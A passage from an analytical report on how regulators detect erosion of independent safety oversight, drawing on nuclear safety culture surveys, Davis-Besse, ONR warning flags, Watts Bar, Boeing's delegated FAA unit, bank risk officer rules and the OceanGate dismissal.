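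The reported correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. A higher survey score went with fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (−0.37, or 14% of the variation) and in the next (−0.27, or 7%). The strongest correlation for the following year was with chemical impurities in the plant's systems (−0.45, or 20%). The overall score had statistically significant correlations with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but not with the rate of workplace accidents in either year.

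Survey scores also correlated modestly with how closely the NRC supervised a site. The correlation was −0.23 for supervision in 2010, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.30 for 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that problems visible to workers in 2010 may have accumulated until the NRC had to respond, as would be expected if the survey were a leading indicator. However, the published analysis does not adjust the 2011 results for each site's performance in 2010. Old equipment might cause many shutdowns at a site in both years, and workers might rate the site poorly because of the shutdowns in 2010. The survey would then add no predictive information to the shutdown record already available to the NRC.

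The researchers also tested the survey's nine parts together and found that they explained 48% of the variation in the number of safety allegations that workers at each site took to the NRC in 2011. Some of that link is to be expected, because both measures reflect what workers think of their site. The nine parts explained 20% of the variation in unplanned shutdowns in 2011, but nine sets of random numbers would on average explain about 15% across 63 sites. The standard adjustment for this lowers the figures to 39% for allegations and 6% for shutdowns.

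Research in other industries has found relationships of similar strength. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2010 review of 11 studies by Beus and others, which found an average correlation of −0.24 between organisations' safety climate and injuries. Clarke's 2006 review found a correlation of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 in six that followed workers forward in time. By contrast, Neal and Griffin's 2006 five-year study found that safety climate did not predict the next year's accident rate, although workers' behaviour did.

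All these studies are about the attitudes of a whole workforce. A site could have a candid workforce and an oversight team with half its posts empty, so the results cannot show that vacancies or unanswered letters are valid indicators. They do suggest how strong a relationship to expect. Even a correlation of −0.45 leaves 80% of the variation unexplained, so such a measure is useful for deciding which sites to inspect first but not for judging an individual site.

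Evidence on airline finances is more contradictory. Groff reviews four main lines of research:

- Golbe studied 11 large US airlines from 1963 to 1970 and found no relationship between profit and safety.
- Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that more profitable small airlines were slightly safer, with a weaker relationship among large ones.
- Dionne and others found the opposite among small Canadian airlines in 1997, where higher profits went with more accidents. Airlines that spent more on maintenance per departure had fewer.
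- Noronha and Singal compared airlines' bond ratings with later accidents and incidents in 2004. One letter grade went with a difference of about 10% in risk, but only the largest airlines issue bonds.

Profit may be a poor indicator because it combines opposite effects. An airline can raise its profits by cutting maintenance, which increases risk, or reduce them by training its pilots better. Spending on maintenance is more specific, but it could rise because the airline has become more careful or because its aircraft are wearing out.

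A good indicator can also appear uninformative because regulators act on it. Rose suggested that finances and safety might be only weakly related at large airlines because the FAA inspects those in financial trouble more closely. If inspectors respond to every warning and prevent the accidents, the warnings will appear to predict nothing. The same problem would affect any study of oversight teams at sites where the regulator acts on vacancies in those teams.

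A direct test would record vacancies, late replies and overdue actions at many sites, then compare them with what inspectors found in later years, adjusting for each site's initial performance. The number of sites would limit how weak a correlation the test could detect. A correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold with 63 sites, and about 0.44 with 20 sites, which is as strong as the strongest next-year result in the American survey.

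### Monitoring assumptions instead

Leveson argues that decades of searching for general indicators have produced little progress, and that indicators that work across a whole industry may not exist. She proposes that each organisation instead identify the assumptions its own safety depends on and check whether they still hold. In this approach, a leading indicator is a warning that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak.

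The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, illustrates the idea. The arrangements for preventing collisions were based on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty at the Swiss control centre and that airlines trained pilots to follow the aircraft's automatic collision warnings over a controller's conflicting instructions. The centre had not met the staffing assumption at night for some time, and one of the airlines had long neglected the training. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible was not doing it. An industry-wide staffing measure might have missed the absence of one controller at night.

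To find the assumptions, an organisation starts from its hazards, works out what each person or group must do to control them, and asks how each could fail to do it. Leveson applies this method to NASA's Independent Technical Authority. One danger was that its reviews would take so long that engineers began to work around them. The arrangement therefore assumed that reviews would be quick enough for engineers to keep using them, and longer review times would be a sign that this assumption was weakening. NASA would make someone responsible for collecting the times, investigate any significant rise, and change the organisation or the programme to shorten them.

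Each indicator needs a written record of the assumption it tests, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. An oversight team of 12 might assume that it can review every significant plant modification before work starts. The company could test this each month by comparing its list of modifications with the team's reviews. If the team had missed more than one in 20, the agreed action might be to postpone the less urgent modifications until it caught up. The check would detect a shortage of staff, a sudden increase in work or a manager who had stopped telling the team about modifications, but someone would still have to find out which was the cause.

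Writing down beforehand what action to take on a warning is meant to prevent people from explaining the warning away. At Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit identified most of the dangerous practices two years before the 1984 release of toxic gas, but nobody corrected them. Leveson also suggests having people outside the project do the monitoring, because they face less pressure to ignore bad news.

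Leveson's method does not require estimating how likely an assumption is to fail. The organisation should consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. One reason to avoid such estimates is that people tend to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate slow, cumulative ones, such as the gradual loss of experienced reviewers. This makes the list of things to consider longer, but Leveson replies that most of the 250 risks listed in the 2005 study of NASA's Authority did not need continual checking. By comparison, she says, the shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measures each month before the Columbia accident, and none of them helped to predict it.

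The 600 measures are good evidence against collecting data without a clear purpose, but they came from one programme and are weak evidence on whether general indicators can work. The American nuclear survey is some evidence that a general measure can be modestly informative. Support for the alternative is also limited. Dokas and colleagues used a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new to the plant. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to adopt. The method can therefore produce signs that experienced people find useful, but the study does not show that the signs predict accidents. Leveson also developed the accident model behind the method, and BP partly funded her research.

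When indicators differ between companies, a regulator cannot use them to rank companies, and researchers cannot test them across many sites as they tested the nuclear survey. A regulator can still require each company to write down its assumptions, check them and show what it did when one failed. Britain's nuclear baseline already does part of this for staffing.

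## Weak signals, warning flags and staff concerns

Indicators track only what someone has decided to measure. On ordinary visits, inspectors also notice things that no indicator covers and that are too minor for enforcement action, such as a safety manager missing from a planning meeting, or an engineer who stops talking when her boss walks in. Such an observation is a weak signal, which means little alone but may form a pattern with others. Sugden traces the idea to the sociologist Barry Turner, who argued in 1978 that disasters develop while small problems accumulate unnoticed. Turner thought people could see such problems and still miss the danger because they had grown complacent, lacked the technical knowledge to interpret them, or could not convey their importance to others, all of which happened at the NRC before 2002.

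### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers were repairing cracked tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, when one of the tubes tipped over because the steel that should have held it upright was missing. Acidic cooling water had leaked through the cracks and eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the six-inch-thick lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained, and it was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with large uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

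The NRC had inspectors based at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the signs available to them:

- Unexplained leakage of cooling water had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In mid-1998 it rose to as much as 0.8, and after the company repaired a faulty valve in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25.
- Boric acid from the cooling water was clogging air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning before. Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
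- The acid also clogged radiation monitors hundreds of times, and in 1999 their filters contained rust.
- A company official said he had shown an inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them but had no reason to doubt the official.

Each sign seemed to have an explanation or a remedy. The faulty valve accounted for much of the leakage, and the company planned to clean the lid. The leakage was well below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute, but by 2000 it was as much as four times its old rate. Comparing the plant with its own past gave an inspector more reason to worry than comparing it with the limit.

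The inspectors did not know that rust and acid could be signs that the lid was corroding, and the specialists who might have known never heard about either. From 2000 the NRC limited its inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the reports no longer recorded these signs. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, and spent less time discussing such plants in its review meetings. It was short of staff too, and the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000.

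The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the agency had failed to integrate information it already had. GAO recommended a method for identifying early signs of deteriorating safety. The NRC objected that this would draw it into managing plants, and GAO replied that the NRC could analyse changes in a company's performance without telling the company how to run itself. The NRC later revised its inspections to detect weak safety cultures.

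The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Staff at a plant typically write several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors can follow up only a few. NRC officials also told GAO that, had the information reached the right specialists, the agency would still have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern.

### ONR's nine warning flags

ONR took from Davis-Besse the lesson that a regulator needs somewhere to put observations that are individually too small to report. Its inspectors can now record them under nine "warning flags", which ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* (2024) lists as follows:

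- complacency and overconfidence: managers take good past results as proof that nothing needs to change
- compromised decision-making: cost, schedule or convenience comes before safety
- ineffective regulator relations: the company responds badly to scrutiny
- deviation from standards and behaviours: people routinely break rules and nobody objects
- impaired sharing and isolationism: the company does not compare itself with others
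- poorly managed change: managers alter the plant or the organisation without controlling the risks
- missed learning: similar events recur because nobody has dealt with their causes
- inconsistent leadership: leaders are remote, or ignore lapses in the standards they set
- lack of personal ownership and engagement: staff stop reporting problems because they expect no response

ONR's examples of poorly managed change include managers who put a change in too low a category, tolerate high staff turnover, or let specialist skills go without replacing them. Another example is announcing a change and then adding that it is "subject to management of change", which would give an inspector reason to ask whether the company was taking Licence Condition 36 seriously.

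Compromised decision-making includes dismissing a specialist's reasonable concern because everyone is busy, and failing to challenge a parent company's decision. One such dismissal may be justified, but if managers keep dismissing the oversight team's concerns, the team may be losing authority.

ONR uses the regulator relations flag for companies that repeatedly object to planned inspections and argue over findings. The flag also applies to companies that are too friendly, or that accept every recommendation without question and so leave ONR to manage their risks. ONR also uses it to record how a company treats its "internal regulators", meaning its own oversight staff, so it is the flag most directly concerned with independent challenge.

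Inspectors record good signs as well as bad ones. Every so often, a site inspector or a specialist in leadership and safety management sorts the observations and looks for trends or for problems concentrated in one part of a site. ONR then decides whether to discuss the pattern with the company, give the site more attention or send specialists. It advises inspectors to describe possible threats, give examples, and ask how the company knows that its culture supports safety. It advises them against calling the culture good or poor, because the flags are not a full assessment.

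ONR derived the flags largely from accident investigations, so nobody knows how common they are at safe sites. The inquiries into NASA, BP and the Nimrod have the same limitation.

### Testing the flags at two sites

Sugden, an ONR inspector, describes a trial of the flags in one ONR subdivision, where about 20 inspectors and assessors covered two licensed sites. The team attended a presentation and practised thinking of examples. Inspectors then met monthly to report what they had noticed, at first with coaching from a specialist. They collected about 30 observations a month, good and bad, for around 12 months. Typical subjects were the use of procedures, protective equipment and the reporting of events.

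After about six months, five inspectors printed the observations on sticky notes and placed each one on a wall chart for the flag it seemed to fit. They settled unclear cases by discussion. The group then split in two to look for themes under each flag, moved notes that fitted better elsewhere, and wrote a summary of the evidence.

The results showed good behaviour in some areas and more warning flags in others. ONR used them to plan its inspections and decide how much attention each site needed. Some flags had no observations, which led inspectors to ask whether those flags were relevant or whether their inspections were missing something. The team also found that a good sign was not always the opposite of a bad one, so ONR wrote a one-page guide to the good signs. It also widened the flag for poorly managed change to cover plant and processes as well as organisation.

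In a second trial, ONR used the flags to guide a dedicated inspection of one company's culture. Sugden reports that the company and the inspectors both appreciated the results, but that inspectors needed guidance on how to present them. When ONR consulted industry and other regulators on its draft guide, some questioned whether inspectors had the skills to collect the flags and how they would avoid bias.

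Sugden reports that inspectors became more aware of culture and more confident in recording weak signals. These benefits are useful, but the account does not include a test of whether two inspectors would place the same note under the same flag. The group discussed doubtful notes together, so its agreement does not show whether inspectors would classify them the same way independently. ONR also did not report whether the flags predicted later incidents or enforcement, and it did not compare the two sites with others where inspectors worked in the usual way.

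The numbers were also small for detecting trends. Six months at 30 observations a month gives about 180, or ten for each flag at each site if they are spread evenly over nine flags and two sites. A count that averages ten will differ from ten by three or more about 43% of the time by chance alone. A rise from ten notes to 13 is therefore a reason to read the notes but weak evidence that anything has changed.

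### Staff who fear raising concerns

Employees see far more of a plant than inspectors do, but they may be afraid to report what they see. The NRC expects nuclear companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. An employee can normally tell a supervisor, enter the problem in the plant's corrective action programme, or go to an employee concerns programme that is independent of line management. Someone who trusts none of these can go to the NRC, which calls such a report an allegation.

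The NRC distinguishes between a "chilling effect", in which an event or decision makes one person or a few people afraid to speak up, and a "chilled work environment", in which the fear affects a whole group or plant. A single allegation may be enough to start a review but cannot show how widespread the fear is, so inspectors interview other employees and check how the company handled earlier concerns.

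If they find a chilled environment, the NRC can send the company what it calls a chilling-effect letter. The letter is public and is not itself a penalty. The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), which it sent to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) about the Watts Bar plant, asked for an in-depth assessment and a plan within 30 days. In the plan, TVA had to:

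1. describe immediate steps to assure acceptable performance during the assessment
2. explain how people independent of the affected department would carry it out
3. evaluate how well TVA had implemented an earlier NRC order on the same subject
4. explain how it would check whether other departments had the problem
5. describe its corrective actions and how it would measure their effectiveness
6. address the past effectiveness of its corrective action and employee concerns programmes

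The NRC also asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter promptly, and wanted a meeting about two weeks after receiving the plan.

### Watts Bar

TVA, a utility owned by the federal government, had been warned about staff fears before. In 2009 the NRC issued an order covering TVA's three nuclear sites after investigations at its Browns Ferry plant, one of which found that TVA had demoted a mechanic for raising a safety concern. The TVA inspector general's *Request for Final Action* (2017) includes an analysis by the consultants NTD of what followed at Watts Bar. A 2013 survey placed Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety conscious work environment, and 82% of the 1,203 written comments were negative. For its next survey, in 2015, TVA used a firm with no trend data on the nuclear industry.

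On 11 November 2015, operators were starting up one of the Watts Bar reactors when the water level in its pressuriser, which controls the pressure of the cooling water, rose uncontrollably. They brought the level down by putting another system into service, but did not follow procedures or record the event accurately. According to the NRC's later enforcement letter, *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*, the agency learned of the event that month and began an inspection. In December an employee told the NRC that people at the plant had difficulty raising safety issues.

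TVA's employee concerns programme hired two outside consultants, who interviewed 45 operations staff in early 2016. All 45 said they would raise a safety concern with their supervisor or managers, but 33% were not confident they could do so without retaliation. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their trust in their unit supervisors at 4.9 and in the site vice president at 1.91. The vice president and other senior managers rejected the finding that staff were afraid.

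When the NRC sent its letter on 23 March 2016, it had found no serious safety violations but had concluded that operators feared retaliation and that people outside the control room had unduly influenced them. In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA agreed that the operations department had a problem, and in May it told the NRC that the problem was confined to that department. However, TVA's own survey had found that only 34% of security staff, 50% of chemistry staff and 55% of maintenance staff believed they could raise any problem without fear. An NRC inspection completed that September found weaknesses across the site, although conditions in operations had improved.

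The employee concerns programme should have protected against this. TVA OIG published NTD's finding that the programme's staff had edited the consultants' report to remove the term "chilled work environment", except in quotations from an informant. They had also written a summary that called the environment "degraded", a term with no regulatory consequences. In 2014 TVA had planned to train these staff to recognise a chilled environment. By early 2016, according to NTD, instructions from TVA's lawyers allowed them to conclude that an environment was not chilled, but did not allow them to conclude that it was. If this is correct, the programme had lost authority in a way that its headcount and reporting line would not have shown.

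NTD also found that TVA's quality assurance staff and nuclear safety review board had missed the warning signs. TVA accepted that its managers had helped to create the chilled environment, but questioned the methods of the review, which relied on more than 400 interviews by the inspector general rather than a random sample of staff. The NRC's findings support part of NTD's criticism. In March 2017 the NRC found that TVA had failed to carry out parts of the 2009 order, had given it inaccurate information, and lacked clear criteria for judging its own safety culture. In the same inspection, however, the NRC (2017) judged that the audits and self-assessments it sampled adequately supported nuclear safety.

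After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued another order, in which TVA agreed to many corrective actions. TVA was still reporting its progress at a public meeting in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

The fines came much later and were for other offences. The NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions* records proposed penalties of $903,471 in November 2020 for the start-up, a procedure that staff had improperly changed, and incomplete and inaccurate information that an employee gave investigators. In July 2021 the NRC withdrew its finding that some of the violations were wilful and reduced the total to $303,471, the amount it had proposed for the inaccurate information. In a separate case in 2020, it imposed a penalty of $606,942 for reprisals against two employees, one at TVA's Sequoyah plant and one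 in its corporate office, who had raised concerns about a chilled environment. Nuclear News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations* (2020) reported that TVA denied all four violations in that case.

Watts Bar shows that allegations and interviews can expose a problem that a company's own oversight has missed or played down. It also suggests that this can take a long time, because the NRC's letter came more than two years after the 2013 survey and four months after the start-up.

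### From signals to a finding of erosion

Fear among operators is a sign of poor safety culture, but it does not prove that independent oversight has eroded. The warning flags are similarly broad, so ONR uses them to decide where to look. It may then have specialists inspect nuclear safety advice and independent challenge. They can compare posts, powers and access with an earlier baseline, which sticky notes cannot replace.

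Inspectors also tend to see what they expect. At Davis-Besse, they asked fewer questions because the plant had a good reputation. A bad reputation can have the opposite effect, because inspectors who visit a site twice as often may record twice as many bad signs even if the site is no worse than others. ONR tries to limit bias by recording good signs as well as bad ones, combining notes from several inspectors, and checking a pattern against other evidence, such as incidents and assessments, before raising it with the company. It could also divide the number of notes by the time spent on site and have two people sort the same notes separately.

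A rise in reported concerns is ambiguous too, because staff may be encountering more problems or becoming more willing to report them. Employees at Watts Bar reported 54 concerns to the NRC from 2012 to 2015, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation With Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016), a press report. They made 34 allegations in 2016, the most at any American plant. The monthly average rose from 2.25 in the first eight months of that year to four in the last four, after TVA had begun its corrective actions. The increase concerned TVA's inspector general, but the NRC's letter, which TVA had to publicise to its staff, may also have encouraged people to come forward. Sequoyah had the second-highest total, 18, yet a separate TVA OIG review found that its operators generally felt free to raise concerns.

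Comparing internal reports with allegations can help separate these explanations. Suppose staff report 100 concerns internally and five to the NRC in one year. If the next year's figures are 140 and five, reporting has probably improved or the plant has more problems. If they are 60 and 20, staff are probably losing trust in the internal routes. TVA's survey found evidence of such a loss at Watts Bar, where 12 of 15 first-line supervisors did not regard the employee concerns programme as a way to raise concerns. Eleven of the 12 preferred the inspector general, whom they trusted to keep them anonymous.

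A lack of reported concerns is the hardest signal to interpret, because staff who report five concerns a year may have noticed only five problems, or they may have noticed 20 and been afraid to mention the other 15. An inspector can compare their reports with problems that audits or breakdowns reveal, and can interview staff away from their managers. But interviews and surveys may fail if staff distrust the people running them. When TVA's staff tried to survey the maintenance workers who look after the plant's instruments, some refused to answer, and one turned his identity badge around to avoid being identified. One Watts Bar manager said that a senior leader had told him to discipline a subordinate for letting employees give critical answers to a survey, so a better score the following year might only have meant that employees had learned to be careful.

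## Appointment, dismissal and interference: protecting the people in safety roles

Inspectors can rarely measure fear among safety staff directly, but they can put a date on a dismissal, a resignation, or a demand that a named inspector sign a form. Some regulators therefore monitor the people in safety roles as well as the structure around them, and require a report or a conversation after certain events. For example, a bank that removes its head of risk may have to explain why to its supervisor. The removal may be justified, so it does not prove that oversight has eroded, but it gives the supervisor a reason to ask and a short list of people to question.

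Checks that cover only structure can miss such events. Suppose the chemical company's ten engineers still report to a safety director on the board. The chief executive dismisses the director for holding up a project and appoints a more accommodating successor within a week. The organisation chart, headcount and budget are unchanged, but the engineers have seen that holding up a project can get someone dismissed.

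### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA must confirm that airliner designs and each aircraft built to them meet its safety standards. It delegates much of this work to manufacturers under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took its present form in 2005. An authorised company has a unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests, inspect aircraft and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has held this authority since 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members.

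A unit member doing delegated work is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still employs her. If she decides that an aircraft does not meet the standard, its delivery may be delayed, and someone who misses a target as a result may have a say in her next pay rise. An ordinary oversight team has the same problem when it reports to the managers it checks. The problem matters more here because the unit member's signature replaces the regulator's, so if she gives in to pressure, the FAA may never look at the item she approved.

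Delegation lets the FAA rely on unit members who know the aircraft well and use its own inspectors elsewhere. How independently those members can challenge Boeing depends on how well their FAA role is insulated from their Boeing one.

Concern about that insulation grew after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two enforcement cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had structured its unit improperly and had interfered with or unduly pressured its members. The other included a similar allegation about an aircraft inspection.

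### Boeing's restructuring

In 2019 Boeing decided that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also opened an online portal, Speak Up, which members of its ODA unit could use to report undue pressure. In 2021 it created a chief aerospace safety officer under the chief engineer and separated the ODA unit's administration from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise ODA unit members on problems at work.

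Congress had ordered an independent review of the system in 2020. A panel that included specialists from NASA and the FAA began work in March 2023, and the FAA published the panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. It concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs.

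Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently towards them or gave them new assignments they had not requested. It is hard to prove that such treatment is retaliation, because a manager can usually give another reason for a reassignment or a small pay rise, but other members can still conclude that their colleague was punished for raising concerns.

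Boeing had also only partly implemented the new reporting lines. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An inspector who relied on the new organisation chart would have concluded that these engineers had gained independence, but asking them who had set their last assignment might have shown otherwise.

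In Boeing's annual audit of engineers in the unit, the supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could help judge how well she had performed her FAA duties. The panel recommended considering whether to exclude people outside the unit from the audit. It also found that managers responsible for appraisals and discipline might investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. Employees doubted that Speak Up reports would stay anonymous and preferred to take safety concerns to their managers.

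Some of the pressure came from the FAA itself. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member loses authority when the regulator approves something she has refused to approve, even if nobody at Boeing has threatened her.

The panel's evidence is better on how retaliation could happen than on how often it did. The panel published no count of unit members who had experienced retaliation, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing's own data could have helped settle the question, but when the panel asked for measures of whether the changes had worked, the company supplied none. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring their effect. The FAA's *Review Panel’s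 Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

### What US law forbids

The 2020 act that created the panel also made interference an offence. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* subjects a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to a civil penalty for interfering with a unit member's delegated work. It defines two forms of interference. One is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. The other is giving the member duties that conflict with her work for the FAA.

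The unit member must promptly report each incident of interference to a designated office at the company. That office must investigate and tell the FAA about the incident, its findings and any action it took. The FAA should therefore hear about interference even when the company considers the matter closed.

Unit members can take their concerns directly to the FAA. The U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations* bars the company and the FAA from prohibiting contact between unit members and FAA staff. It also requires the FAA to assign safety advisers who communicate regularly with the members authorised to decide whether designs comply. These provisions protect two things a safety function can lose, information and access, though the access is to the regulator rather than the company's board.

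Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft, engines or propellers, under a U.S. law that forbids it to delegate the decision to the company. Boeing therefore cannot fill the unit with compliant employees unless the FAA approves each one.

The law is weaker against the quiet forms of retaliation the panel described. A poor pay rise two years after a refusal is neither blatant nor egregious, and an unwanted transfer may not qualify either. These sections also do not require a company to get the FAA's consent before dropping someone from the unit. The company must record the names and responsibilities of the unit's members, so an inspector could compare the lists from two different years and ask what had happened to anyone missing from the later one.

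How well the reporting duty works depends on the quality of the reports. In 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the FAA's oversight of Boeing and cited 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had passed on to the agency. The FAA had been slow to resolve such allegations because it had not required Boeing to provide enough information about them, according to *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*, a news report on the audit. The FAA often could not tell from Boeing's reports what had happened.

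### Returning authority to Boeing

The FAA can also protect unit members by limiting the authority it grants the company. That authority is worth far more to Boeing than any fine so far. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the last approval before delivery, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2022 it renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years instead of the usual five. The FAA would look for improvement in areas including interference, independence and self-audits, and expected proof that the changes worked before the next renewal, according to conditions quoted in a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

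On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The accident exposed serious problems in Boeing's factories, but it is weak evidence that unit members had yielded to pressure over the final certificate, because the FAA was issuing those certificates for the 737 MAX itself at the time. Five months earlier, FAA officials had asked their superiors to let Boeing resume issuing them, citing improved quality. The inspector general found that the FAA's data showed quality declining.

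The FAA renewed the ODA for another three years from 1 June 2025. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) quotes the agency's statement, which listed policies against interference, the unit's ability to audit itself and its ability to work independently among the criteria. The statement reported improvement in "most areas", a phrase that does not identify which areas had not improved.

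In September the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality control violations, and the FAA had found hundreds of these at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

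This incident is the clearest evidence that pressure continued after the restructuring. It also suggests that the protections did some good, since the member reached an unwelcome conclusion and the FAA found out. The FAA proposed the fine against Boeing rather than the employee. The personal penalty in the 2020 act covers only supervisors, so a colleague or scheduler who applied the same pressure would not face it.

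Boeing paid the $3.1 million FAA fine in 2026, but the payment did not become public until September (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The FAA confirmed the payment to Reuters (*Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Until then, an outsider could have known that the FAA had alleged interference but not how the case had ended.

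Two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, so their findings could be compared. If pressure were making Boeing's unit members overlook defects, they should have found fewer than the FAA's inspectors did in similar aircraft. After eight months of comparable findings, the FAA (2026) returned the task to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

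The alternating weeks tested the inspections more directly than any survey could. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so it had a strong reason not to interfere with its inspectors. The comparison also provides little evidence about the engineers in the unit who approve designs, or about what happens to an inspector's career after she rejects an aircraft. Now that the trial is over, the FAA could learn more by repeating the alternation occasionally, at short notice.

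### Chief risk officers in banks

Banking regulators have more explicit rules about removal. A bank's chief risk officer leads the staff who monitor whether its lending and investments could ruin it. This is a second-line role in the three lines model, so the officer is part of management, but the job includes challenging people who earn the bank's profits and often have more influence.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, said in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that a chief risk officer should have no financial or managerial responsibility for any part of the bank that earns revenue, and should not also be the finance director or chief operating officer. The officer should report to the board or its risk committee, and non-executive directors should be able to meet the officer without other managers present.

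The board or its risk committee should approve the appointment, dismissal, pay and budget of a bank's risk officer. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to dismiss an officer they find troublesome therefore has to persuade the directors first, knowing that the supervisor will ask why afterwards.

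The Basel principles are not law, but the European Union made part of them binding in its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, which member states put into national law. A bank's head of risk must be an independent senior manager with access to the directors who oversee the executives. The bank must not remove the head of risk without those directors' prior approval. A small bank may give the job to another senior person if this creates no conflict of interest. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority add that a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor about a removal and the main reasons for it.

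These rules protect the post-holder better against the chief executive than against the board. If the directors are tired of warnings, they can approve the dismissal, and the supervisor learns of it only after they have decided. Britain's nuclear regulator has more power over a comparable change, because it can halt a reorganisation that downgrades the head of safety. But replacing an individual with an equally qualified successor would not normally trigger the British procedure, although it would trigger the European one.

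### Eight months without a chief risk officer

A rule about dismissal does not help if the post is left empty. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender with about $200 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. American rules required a bank of that size to have a chief risk officer, but its chief risk officer had left the role in April 2022 and a permanent successor did not take over for about eight months.

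The gap coincided with a rapid rise in interest rates in 2022, which reduced the value of the long-term bonds in which the bank had invested heavily. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published by its vice chair Michael Barr in April 2023, found that the bank had removed hedges against higher rates. In April 2022 it had also changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made its exposure appear smaller without reducing it.

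The review also found that the bank had been breaching its own long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. It had a chief risk officer for most of that time. The vacancy was probably one sign of a board that gave risk management too little attention, and filling it sooner might have made little difference to these decisions.

The vacancy was still a useful warning because it was visible months before the failure and could be recognised without judging the bank's culture. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisors criticised the board's oversight and the bank's risk management, but the review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. A rule requiring action after, say, three months without a permanent officer would have given them a deadline.

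### The dismissal at OceanGate

OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, was not subject to a comparable rule. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote an inspection report that listed safety problems with its new submersible, Titan. The company dismissed him within days. Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower retaliation complaints, and OceanGate sued him. The two sides later settled, and Lochridge dropped the complaint.

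Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The US Coast Guard's 2025 report found that the company had used dismissals and the threat of dismissal to discourage employees from raising safety concerns. It called OSHA's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity for the government to intervene, and criticised poor coordination between OSHA and the Coast Guard.

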